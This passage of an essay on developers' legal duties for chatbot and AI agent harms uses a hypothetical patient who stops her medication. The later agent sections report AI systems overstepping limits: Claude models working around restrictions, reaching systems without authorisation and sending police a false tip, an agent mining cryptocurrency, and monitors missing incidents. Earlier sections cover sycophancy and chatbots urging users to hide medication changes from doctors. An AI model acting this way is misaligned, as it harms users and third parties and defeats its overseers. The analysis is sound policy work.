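The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI knew enough to have to act. The families' case is closer to *Tarasoff* than the Florida case because somebody had noticed a danger and made a decision about it. But the therapists in *Tarasoff* had met their patient, who had allegedly threatened an identifiable woman. If a court held that companies have a duty to warn only when they have flagged an account, they would have a reason to stop checking accounts for danger. The families' defective design claim avoids this problem because it does not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI had read the conversations.

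In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said that it had suspended his account the day before, as soon as it heard about the situation. Her lawyer said that it had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge kept the account blocked for the time being and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his conversations. The order did not settle whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. Blocking the account was an easy precaution to require because it imposed only a small burden compared with the harm she feared.

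### A case like Nora's

The closest case to Nora's began in October 2026. Bowen Wan, a software engineer at Amazon who had epilepsy, had died that February. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for gradually reducing her anti-seizure medicine. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they accuse ChatGPT of effectively practising medicine without a licence.

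According to her parents' lawsuit against OpenAI, Wan cut her daily dose of an epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to nothing. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died* reports that her parents also allege ChatGPT advised her to hide the change from her doctors.

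That last allegation would seriously weaken the user view if her parents could prove it. Much of the case for blaming Nora is that she never rang her doctor. A patient is harder to blame for keeping something from her doctors if the adviser she trusted told her to. A dosing schedule also tells the patient exactly what to do each day, which goes further than the arguments and praise that Nora received.

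OpenAI could argue that Wan had already decided to stop her medicine, and that the schedule might even have lowered her risk because reducing the dose gradually was safer than stopping at once. But the schedule should be compared with the response of a careful system, which would have explained the danger and urged her to involve her doctors. Her parents would still have to show that she would probably have listened, and that the medicine would probably have kept her alive, since people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly despite treatment.

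The parents of Samuel Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, make the related claim that ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed medical adviser and "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Both families make the argument from reliance, which assumes that a company whose system takes on a doctor's role also takes on some of a doctor's duties. But people without licences often give one another medical advice, so the families would do better to emphasise how far OpenAI invited people to rely on ChatGPT than its lack of a licence.

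### The states' claims about safety

Public officials are suing as well. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The eight states share outside lawyers, and much of the wording in their lawsuits is identical, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Florida had filed a similar case in June.

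They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples include dangerous medical advice and the encouragement of suicide and delusions. They also object to the collection of children's data and argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent.

In the claim about safety, the states accuse OpenAI of a lack of candour, which is one of the duties that Lange thinks developers owe their users. The states don't have to prove what Nora would have done with a more careful chatbot, because a state can usually object to a misleading statement without showing that it caused a particular injury. For the same reason, a victory for the states might change how OpenAI describes or designs ChatGPT without establishing that the company was at fault for anyone's stroke. The states would still have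 to show that OpenAI's statements were definite enough to mislead people. A claim that a system has passed a particular safety test is easier to disprove than a claim that it is trustworthy.

Manipulation will probably be harder to prove than misleading statements, at least if it requires intent. OpenAI said the sycophancy of its 2025 update was a side effect of training that it had failed to notice. That would be a poor defence against a claim of carelessness but a better one against a claim of deliberate manipulation.

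Calvert (2026) argues in *Why Regulate Chatbots?* that, whether or not the state wins, Florida's lawsuit is likely to give other claimants a model to follow and lawmakers a list of alleged problems to consider.

### What no court has yet decided

By early December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot company was at fault for a death or serious injury that followed a user's conversations. Several narrower questions are also open:

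- whether a more careful system would have changed what a particular user did
- whether a competent adult's decision to follow a chatbot's advice relieves the company of liability
- whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech, and if so, whose
- how to divide fault between the user, the company that runs the chatbot and the company that supplied the model

The question about competent adults is the most relevant to Nora. *Raine* concerns a teenager, and Soelberg was allegedly delusional, so courts could decide both cases without saying much about a 58-year-old woman who could weigh reasons for herself. The cases about Wan and the Florida pastor are more likely to produce a ruling that applies to her.

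Settlements may also make the eventual verdicts hard to interpret. A company has most reason to settle the cases with the worst conversations, because a jury would read them. If the weaker cases go to trial, victories for the companies would be weak evidence of how often their chatbots do harm.

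## What developers can reasonably be required to do about influence

A court can order a company to pay only after someone has been harmed. Legislators can require precautions beforehand, and several American states have done so for chatbots since 2025. Most of these rules protect children, so it matters which of them should also protect an adult like Nora.

### What American law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots". The text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) defines these as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot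 Legislation* warns that companies may be unsure whether general-purpose chatbots count. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some of them, because it depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it. A chatbot that discussed Nora's fears with her for three weeks would probably qualify.

The company must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also publish and follow a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

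None of this would have helped Nora, who was not suicidal and knew she was talking to a machine. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft of the law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use, but the enacted version left that out.

California went much further in SB 1119 (called Adam's Law after Adam Raine), which its governor signed on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect users under 18. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't send push notifications. The chatbot also can't normally use earlier conversations in later ones, though this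 rule is looser from the age of 16.

Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things to a child. These include trying to diagnose or treat an illness, discouraging the child from telling a professional or suitable adult about a health concern, and "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites a letter that 42 state attorneys general sent to AI companies in December 2025. The letter includes a parent's report that a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and how to hide this from their parents.

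If Nora were 17, these rules would address most of what went wrong in her conversations, but the rule on flattery might still miss some harmful replies. A June 2026 draft defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences with the purpose or main effect of increasing engagement. The final wording is easier to apply because nobody has to show a link to engagement, but it covers praise rather than agreement. It would clearly prohibit "I am so proud of you", but it might allow a calm reply that agreed with Nora's mistake about her tablets, which could do just as much harm.

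Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, six months before most of the replacements take effect.

New York's governor signed a similar law on 28 October 2026. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that the law bars 12 categories of chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) lists building emotional dependency among them and reports penalties of up to $25,000.

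Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026, the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but without the duty of care that senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, which also deal with chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

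### What European law adds for adults

The European Union's AI Act protects adults as well as children from some kinds of manipulation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the main ban, in Article 5(1)(a), into elements that amount to this:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour.
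3. They appreciably impair that person's ability to make an informed decision.
4. The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
5. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "effect" matters for Nora. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that changes to the original proposal extended the ban to harmful distortion that nobody intended. According to DLA Piper, the European Commission's draft guidelines also don't require that any human intended to deceive. But the company could argue that flattery that emerged by accident is not a "purposefully manipulative" technique. The fourth element again raises the question of whether Nora would have stopped anyway.

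A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Nora's fear of ending up like her mother does not fit easily into any of these categories. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines treat companion systems designed to be more engaging as unlikely to cause significant harm if they use no manipulation or deception. So the Act does not ban a system simply for being designed to engage users.

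Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines have been available since 2 August 2025 and can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. But a fine would not pay for Nora's care.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is meant to provide compensation. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Pliauskaite (2024) confirms in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* that this includes AI systems and software supplied as a service. If a company launched its chatbot before that date and later replaces the underlying model, whether the directive applies may depend on how much the replacement changes the chatbot.

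Under the Directive, Nora would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of how they will foreseeably use it. Several provisions would make her task easier:

- Once she had shown that her claim was plausible, a court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it refused, the court would presume a defect.
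- If she proved a defect and her injury was of a kind typical of it, the court would presume that the defect caused the injury, unless the company showed otherwise.
- The company could not use its terms of service to exclude its liability to her.
- Her clinic's mistakes would not reduce what the company owed her, although her own fault could.

Nora could show only a 40 per cent chance that the chatbot made the difference, so her claim would fail in negligence. It could succeed under the presumption about causation, because the company would have to produce evidence that she would have stopped anyway.

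As in American law, she would first have to separate the product from its words. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the older directive, that dangerously wrong health advice in a column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The ruling would protect the publisher of Nora's leaflet, but perhaps not a company whose training rewarded its AI for agreeing with users.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to bring claims based on fault, such as carelessness. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

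### Which safeguards work

The laws leave companies much choice in how to make their chatbots safer. Each of the main options has some drawback for users.

| Safeguard | Harm it addresses | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Testing long conversations before release | Faults that build up over days or weeks | New versions arrive later |
| Reducing sycophancy | Replies that endorse users' mistakes | A less pleasant chatbot, or one that contradicts people who are right |
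| Not pursuing engagement against users' interests | Replies that keep people talking when they should stop | Loss of some features people like |
| Detecting crisis or delusion | Encouragement of suicide, violence or delusions | False alarms and less privacy |
| Referring people to human help | Reliance on the chatbot alone | Frustration, if a referral replaces an answer |
| Disclosing limits | Misplaced trust | Very little |
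| Checking age | Children using systems unsuited to them | Adults have to prove their age |
| Keeping records | Harm that nobody can trace | Private conversations stay on file |

The evidence is strongest for requiring developers to reduce sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that it affects what people intend to do, and Shapira and colleagues showed that training can raise or lower it. Neither study followed patients, so the effect on medical decisions is unknown. Many users prefer a flattering chatbot, so a company that makes its chatbot franker may lose customers to competitors. A legal duty would bind those competitors too, which is a good reason to impose one.

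Long conversations need separate tests because small error rates add up. Suppose a chatbot wrongly gives in to a user's mistake in only 2 per cent of replies, and Nora raises three doubts an evening for 20 evenings. If each reply is independent of the others, the chance that it gives in at least once is:

1 − 0.98^60 ≈ 0.70

This chatbot would look very reliable in a test of single replies, yet it would probably fail her at some point. Real replies are not independent, and one concession may well make the next more likely. Akbulut and colleagues found a problem in a trial of only two days, before their main study. Adam's Law requires a risk assessment but does not explicitly require it to include long conversations.

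The evidence about engagement is indirect. Flattery seems to bring people back, so training a chatbot on return visits could plausibly teach it to flatter. A ban on "optimising for engagement" would be hard to enforce because people also return to things that help them. The attorneys general asked companies to separate revenue decisions from safety decisions. This request is more practical, since an investigator could check whether a company had rejected a safer version of its chatbot because people used it less.

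Detecting a crisis is difficult because crises are rare. The committee reports that, according to OpenAI's data, roughly 560,000 of the company's weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania, which is a tiny share of the total. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and a detector flags 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 90 people who are in crisis and 999 who are not.

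A California bill described by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) proposed interrupting the conversation only after two credible signs of crisis within 72 hours. If the detector judged two messages from each user independently, it would flag 81 of the people in crisis and only about 10 others. But it would often misjudge the same user twice, since a novelist writing about suicide would trigger it repeatedly. Waiting for a second sign also delays help for someone in immediate danger. A sensible compromise would be to ask a gentle question after the first sign and pause the conversation after the second.

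Companies can count referrals more easily than they can tell whether those referrals help, as the dispute over Adam Raine's death illustrates. From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but not how many of those users call. A useful referral for Nora would have come after an answer to her question and included what to ask a pharmacist.

General warnings have the weakest support, since labels did little to protect people in the experiments on sales talk and flattery. The attorneys general also want companies to notify users who may have received harmful sycophantic replies, much as a carmaker writes to owners about faulty brakes. This looks more promising. If the company had discovered the problem before Nora's stroke, a message saying that its chatbot had wrongly encouraged people to stop their medication might have prompted her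 to see her doctor. Companies could measure how many people act on such messages.

The value of an age check depends on the protections it triggers. Under Adam's Law, a child's phone or computer can pass an age bracket to the app. Eichen and Leong explain that where this is impossible, proposed rules would accept methods such as facial analysis or identity documents, but not the user's own statement of their age. Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that age verification was already ineffective on social media. To limit the loss of privacy, New York makes companies delete the data afterwards and offer a method that doesn't require government identification.

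Records help people after they have been harmed, and companies may be more careful if they know they might have to produce them. Adam's Law requires companies to keep conversations for at least three years if they indicate serious self-harm by a child. Companies must also keep the documents needed for audits while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. In a case like Nora's, the company's own test results would be more useful than a permanent archive of everyone's conversations, and keeping those results would not reduce users' privacy.

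### What companies say they do

Most of the measures the committee lists are for teenagers. Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18. OpenAI said parents could link their accounts to their teenager's, switch off memory and be notified if the system detected acute distress. Meta introduced parental controls with daily time limits, and Google tightened content rules for teenagers using its Gemini chatbot.

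These are announcements, and the committee's list gives no figures for how many teenagers the measures protected. Adam's Law should produce better evidence. By 2029, large companies that let children use their chatbots must have independent auditors examine their safeguards, including any tests of whether the safeguards work. The public will see only a high-level summary, which may not be enough for outside researchers to judge the results.

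### Whether protection treats adults as children

A two-hour daily limit would insult Nora, and a rule against discussing treatment would stop her from asking sensible questions about her tablets. Even for children, such rules can go too far. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he thought it might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to a federal bill, arguing that families should be able to make different choices.

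This is a good objection to rules that restrict what adults may ask or how long they may talk, but a much weaker one to rules about the quality of the answers. Someone who takes Feinberg's defence of autonomy seriously should welcome rules about quality, because a frank chatbot would still have left the decision to Nora.

Adam's Law could still affect adults. A company that doesn't check ages must give everyone the children's protections, including the time limits, and can't lift those limits for a user unless it knows that person is not a child. Adults may therefore have to choose between proving their age and accepting a child's settings. Lawmakers should consider that burden when they decide which protections to put behind an age check.

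### Whether heavy duties favour large companies

The cost of an audit can burden small companies more than large ones. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 10 per cent for one that earns $10 million. The American Innovators Network, an association, raised this concern about Adam's Law, and a business coalition led by CalChamber (2026) opposed an earlier version unless legislators amended it. Ambrose adds that states have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, and complying with many different rules is easier for a company with a large legal department. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI, by contrast, supported the law.

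A large company like OpenAI can support a law because it is reasonable, because it burdens rivals, or both, so its support does not show that the law is bad. To limit the burden on smaller companies, California exempted those with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032 but kept their other duties. Revenue is a crude measure of danger, because a small companion app may have millions of lonely users and hardly any safety staff. The number of users and the kind of advice the system gives would be better measures.

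The Product Liability Directive protects small firms more carefully. A large manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover compensation from that firm. The injured person can still claim in full, and the large manufacturer bears the cost.

### Vulnerability and role

Children are an easy group to define, and few people object to giving them extra protection. Adjusting developers' duties to the vulnerability of adults is harder. To find out that Nora was afraid of becoming like her mother, the company would have to analyse her private conversations, and the same information could help a chatbot exploit that fear. Her vulnerability also depended on the subject, so she might have been quite hard to mislead about her mortgage, for example.

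A company's duties to adult users should depend mainly on what it built its system to do and what people foreseeably use it for. A company that offers a general assistant should test long conversations, train against sycophancy and make sure the system states serious medical risks frankly to everyone. Companion apps need stricter limits on fostering dependence because they sell attachment. A system sold as a medical adviser should meet standards closer to a clinician's. If a user mentions a crisis or seems deluded, the chatbot can respond to what they have said without the company keeping a profile of their weaknesses.

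These duties would have protected Nora without treating her as a child or requiring anyone to know that she was vulnerable. She would have lost only the chatbot's repeated assurances that she was right.

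## How developer duties change when the system acts as well as advises

An AI agent carries out tasks itself, such as sending messages or making bookings, with little step-by-step direction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives the example of a system that finds the best train from Paris to London and then books the ticket. The chatbot in version three could only talk, so Nora herself had to decide to stop taking her tablets, whereas an agent with access to her pharmacy account could have stopped the supply.

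### Nora's fourth and fifth versions

Suppose Nora's pharmacy posts her medicines in daily sachets of several tablets each, so that she could easily overlook a missing one.

In version four, she has given an AI agent permission to manage her prescriptions. After several evenings of conversation much like those in version three, it recommends that she stop taking her blood-pressure tablets and says it will deal with the pharmacy. She goes to bed meaning to think it over. The agent cancels the refill overnight, and her next sachets arrive without the tablets.

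In version five, she has given the agent access to her pharmacy account only so that it can remind her about deliveries. It has also stored her remark that she didn't want to end up on a dozen drugs like her mother. One night it cancels the refill without her asking and doesn't message her. She keeps taking her sachets, believing they contain everything her doctor prescribed. In both versions, she has a stroke some weeks later.

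| What Nora has | Version three | Version four | Version five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate decision to stop | Yes | No, only an earlier general permission | No |
| A chance to check before the tablets stop | Three weeks | Until the new sachets arrive | None |
| Knowledge that something has happened | Yes | She knows about the advice and could find out about the cancellation | None |

These changes remove most of the support for the user view. Hart and Honoré's principle applies only when someone makes a free and informed choice after the influence and before the harm. In version four, Nora's only choice was to give general permission before the agent recommended anything. In version five, she made no choice about her tablets. She could have counted the tablets in each sachet, but hardly anyone would call her careless for trusting the pharmacy.

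The cause of the stroke also becomes easier to establish. In version three, nobody could tell whether Nora would have stopped taking the tablet anyway. In version five, she was taking whatever came in the sachets, so she would have taken the tablet if it had been included. Version four falls in between, because the company could argue that she would have woken up and decided to stop.

The free-speech defence that Character Technologies raised in *Garcia* would also be much weaker for a system that acts. A company can argue that advice about blood-pressure drugs expresses an idea, but cancelling a refill does not express one.

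### Unintended actions on real websites

Version five is plausible because AI agents have already done things on real websites that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several cases involving its Claude models. Some had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and others had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. A few of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

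In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test in which it had to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the police page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

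Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. But Anthropic did not discover what had happened until 28 September, 72 days later, and it told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If Nora's company had taken 72 days to notice the cancelled refill, it would probably have been too late to prevent her stroke.

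These cases come from Anthropic's own tests and internal work, not from customers' accounts, and they are too few to show how often agents do such things. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, but it describes the false tip as example content that Claude produced for the task without trying to mislead anyone. That makes the tip the closest of these cases to version five. The agent there could take a harmful step and nothing stopped it, which is enough to explain what happened without supposing that it wanted to deceive the police or harm Nora.

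### Whether delegating makes the user more responsible

In version four, Nora freely chose to hand the agent a task that mattered to her health because it was convenient, though she could have allowed it only to send reminders. A shopkeeper who tells an assistant to deal with the post, and never asks about it again, is partly to blame when a tax demand goes unanswered. The case for holding the user partly responsible is stronger if someone else bears the risk. If Nora had let the agent manage her son's medicines too, he could fairly ask why she trusted it and how often she checked.

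However, a permission does not cover everything its words could be stretched to include. Someone who asks a neighbour to look after the garden has not agreed to have the oak tree cut down. Most people would take "manage my prescriptions" to mean ordering medicines and tracking deliveries, and would be astonished if it included stopping a drug. Nora also delegated the task so that she would not have to supervise it, which is presumably why the company thought people would want an agent.

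It would be unreasonable to expect Nora to list everything the system must not do. A critic might say that she should have written more careful instructions, and Krook quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an AI system may take whatever the user forgot to mention to an extreme. But the false police tip suggests that even experts can't foresee everything they need to forbid. Anthropic's staff know these systems far better than Nora does, and their list of prohibitions was still incomplete.

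The company also has more say than Nora over what her permission means. Lange points out that a developer designs the terms of the relationship with a user and can change them, which a doctor can't do on their own with a patient. Nora's company chose the words on the permission screen and trained the agent that interpreted them.

On balance, delegating makes Nora more answerable for her decision to delegate and less answerable for what the agent does. In version four, we can ask why she gave such a broad permission and didn't reply to an alarming recommendation. Those are smaller failings than going three weeks without ringing her doctor. In version five, she allowed reminders but the agent made a cancellation, so she has very little to explain. She would have more to explain if the agent had already cancelled other things without asking and she had ignored it.

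### What makes a system more agentic

Five different features can make one system "more agentic" than another. People often treat them as a single quantity, but it helps to separate them because each gives the developer a different reason for care. Familiar technology has had most of these features for years.

| Feature | Familiar example | Duty it strengthens most |
|---|---|---|
| Starts actions unprompted | A phone that installs updates overnight | Telling the user what it has done |
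| Acts without approval | A spam filter | Asking before steps that could do irreversible harm |
| Persists and remembers | A standing order at a bank | Keeping logs and letting permissions expire |
| Reaches into the world | A cleaner with a house key | Keeping permissions narrow |
| Deals with third parties | An estate agent | Detecting mistakes quickly and repairing them |

People usually check the result of a task they started, but have no reason to check for one the system started by itself. Krook reports that an agent built by the Chinese company Alibaba began mining cryptocurrency during training, which none of its tasks required. Someone who had set it an ordinary programming task would not have thought to look for that. An agent that starts a task by itself should therefore report it promptly in a message the user will see, not just in an activity list, which would not have helped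 Nora.

Approval matters most where a mistake could do lasting damage. A spam filter acts without approval thousands of times a year, but the messages stay in a folder where the user can find them. Cancelling Nora's refill also looks reversible, since she could reorder the tablets in a minute, but a stroke from missing them can't be undone. A developer should therefore consider what would happen if nobody noticed the mistake for a month, as well as whether the software lets the user undo the action.

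The Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, supports asking first in such cases. Suppose agents cancel 100,000 refills a year, and the patient would have objected to 1 in 500 of them, or 200 cancellations. If 1 in 100 of those leads to $500,000 of harm, the total is $1 million a year. Asking each patient to confirm might take 5 cents' worth of their time, or $5,000 a year. Even if half of the patients who would have objected clicked "yes" without reading, asking would prevent $500,000 of harm a year.

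Asking users to approve every web page an agent opens would be a poor precaution. At 5 cents each, a billion pages would cost $50 million, and people would soon learn to approve everything without looking.

Asking for Nora's approval also protects her less if the agent has spent three weeks persuading her. In version four she might well have tapped "yes", because the replies had already eased her doubts. The approval request should therefore state the danger plainly and come from a part of the system that the conversation can't influence. It might include a reminder that her doctor prescribed the drug to prevent strokes and an offer of a call with a pharmacist. A confirmation from the pharmacy would be better still, since the company that flattered her would have no part in it.

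Narrow permissions protect users even when they are not paying attention. If Nora's agent needs only delivery dates, the company can give it read-only access to her account. The agent then cannot make the cancellation in version five, however it interprets her remark about her mother. This is less convenient for Nora, because she would have to grant further access before the agent could reorder anything.

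An agent that keeps working for months can use an old permission for a purpose the user never considered. Access should expire after a while, and the company should log each action along with the permission that allowed it. But logs help only if somebody searches them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only after coming across the overlooked transcripts in August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

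Automatic blocking is faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The software stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works well against behaviour that looks like an attack, but a politely worded tip or a cancelled refill looks like ordinary office work. To catch those, a developer would need a list of sensitive actions, such as changing someone's medicines or writing to the police, and a check on each one. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases it described in October, which is encouraging, though known cases are easier to block than new ones.

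Third parties such as the Philadelphia police need the most protection because, unlike Nora, they never chose the agent or accepted its terms. Krook gives another example, in which an agent published an article attacking a programmer who had rejected its code. Agents should identify themselves as AI when they contact people, so that a pharmacist who received an odd request would know to ring Nora. When something goes wrong, the company should also tell everyone affected and put right what it can, by withdrawing the tip or restoring the refill.

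Since the five features are separable, a developer can offset one by limiting another. An agent that starts tasks without prompting is fairly safe if it can only prepare drafts for Nora to send. The same agent needs much stronger safeguards once it can write to her pharmacy, bank and clinic in her name.

### Why unpredictability calls for more care

Matthias argued that people can't be responsible for what a learning machine does if they can't predict it. With agents, that unpredictability often adds to the developer's responsibility. A zoo needs a good fence because its keepers can't predict when a tiger will try to get out. Similarly, a company that knows it can't predict what its agent will do with access to people's medicines has a reason to restrict that access before anyone uses the agent.

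Uncertainty about how often an agent goes wrong also raises the harm a company should expect. Suppose the company hopes that its agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1 task out of 10,000, but thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100. The average of those two rates is about 1 in 200, roughly fifty times what the company hoped. It should therefore plan for many more mistakes than it hopes for, or do more tests to find out which rate is right.

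Testing an agent for rare but dangerous mistakes can require many tasks. If an agent completes 300 realistic tasks without a dangerous mistake, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 1 in 100. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tasks without one. These figures hold only if the test tasks resemble what users will ask for, so a thousand restaurant bookings would provide little evidence about how safely the agent handles prescriptions.

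Tests can also harm outsiders, as the false tip shows. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects the public but makes the tests less like real use. A developer could restore some realism by building copies of pharmacy and government websites, or by asking the owners of real ones for permission to test on them.

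A company can meet a heavy duty before release without withholding the whole agent. It could let the agent reorder medicines from the start and allow cancellations only after it has good evidence that they are safe. This would address a defender of the industry who reasonably objects that such a duty would keep useful agents from people who need them. An agent that reorders tablets when a patient forgets might prevent more strokes than careless cancellations cause.

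If a company tested its agent thoroughly, gave it narrow permissions and watched for mistakes, it deserves little blame for a kind of harm that no reasonable test would have revealed, though it should still repair the damage. Unpredictability becomes a weaker excuse with each incident that becomes public. After October 2026, a developer could hardly claim not to know that an agent might submit an unwanted form.

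### Which legal model fits

Agency law, which governs people who act through others, seems a natural place to start. When a landlord hires an estate agent, for example, the landlord is the principal. The agent owes the landlord loyalty, and the agent's authorized actions generally bind the landlord. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses these ideas mainly to describe what can go wrong with AI agents.

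According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Kolt identifies three things that are hard to tell about an AI agent: what it knows and should have disclosed, how far its authority extends, and whether it is serving its principal's interests. All three difficulties arise in version four, where Nora could not tell why the agent recommended stopping, her permission was vague, and the company's training may have favoured replies that kept her coming back.

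Principals usually control human agents by rewarding good work, supervising them and enforcing their duties. Kolt warns that these methods may not work on AI agents. Nora can't motivate her agent with a bonus, and it can cancel a refill faster than she can read a message. Kolt therefore proposes building agents around inclusive values, making their actions visible to people, and dividing liability among those who design, operate and use them.

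The legal scholar Anat Lior raises the more basic problem of how to identify the principal. If Nora is the principal, agency law mainly helps the pharmacy, which could say it reasonably relied on a message from someone acting for her. It does little to settle what the company owes Nora, because the company is not obviously her agent and does not give the AI agent its tasks. Krook similarly observes that an AI agent works under a developer's instructions as well as a user's.

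Employer liability, which makes employers pay for harm their staff cause at work, deals with the company more directly. Nora's company trained the agent and profits from its work, so it resembles an employer more than she does. It couldn't avoid liability by proving that it had told the agent not to cancel medicines.

The comparison is imperfect because an employer is normally liable only if the employee did something wrong, and an AI agent is not a person who can be negligent. A court could instead ask whether a human assistant would have been careless to do the same thing. An assistant who cancelled a patient's medicine without asking, for example, would clearly have been careless. Employers also often escape liability when an employee was acting for personal reasons, but that exception would make little sense for an AI agent, which has no personal business outside its work.

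Strict liability for dangerous activities goes further because it does not require fault. Courts have traditionally reserved it for uncommon activities, such as blasting, that remain very dangerous even when people do them properly. Managing prescriptions does not fit, especially if millions of people have an agent do it. Strict liability would be easier to defend for an agent with broad access to hospital systems or a power grid. For ordinary agents, legislators could adopt a narrower rule that makes a company pay for serious harm whenever its agent exceeds the user's permission. This would cover version five without making the company liable for every booking that goes wrong.

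California has taken a more modest step. Under AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In version five, Nora's company could not defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But the law leaves other defences in place, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The company could still make a version of Matthias's argument by saying that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent cancelling medicines. Nora would still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for her claim.

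AB 316 also applies to users. If Nora's agent had cancelled a neighbour's prescription by mistake, she could not defend herself by saying it had acted on its own. She could still argue that she had used it carefully. This is fair, because barring a bad excuse should not make people liable when they took proper care.

### When the agent recruits people

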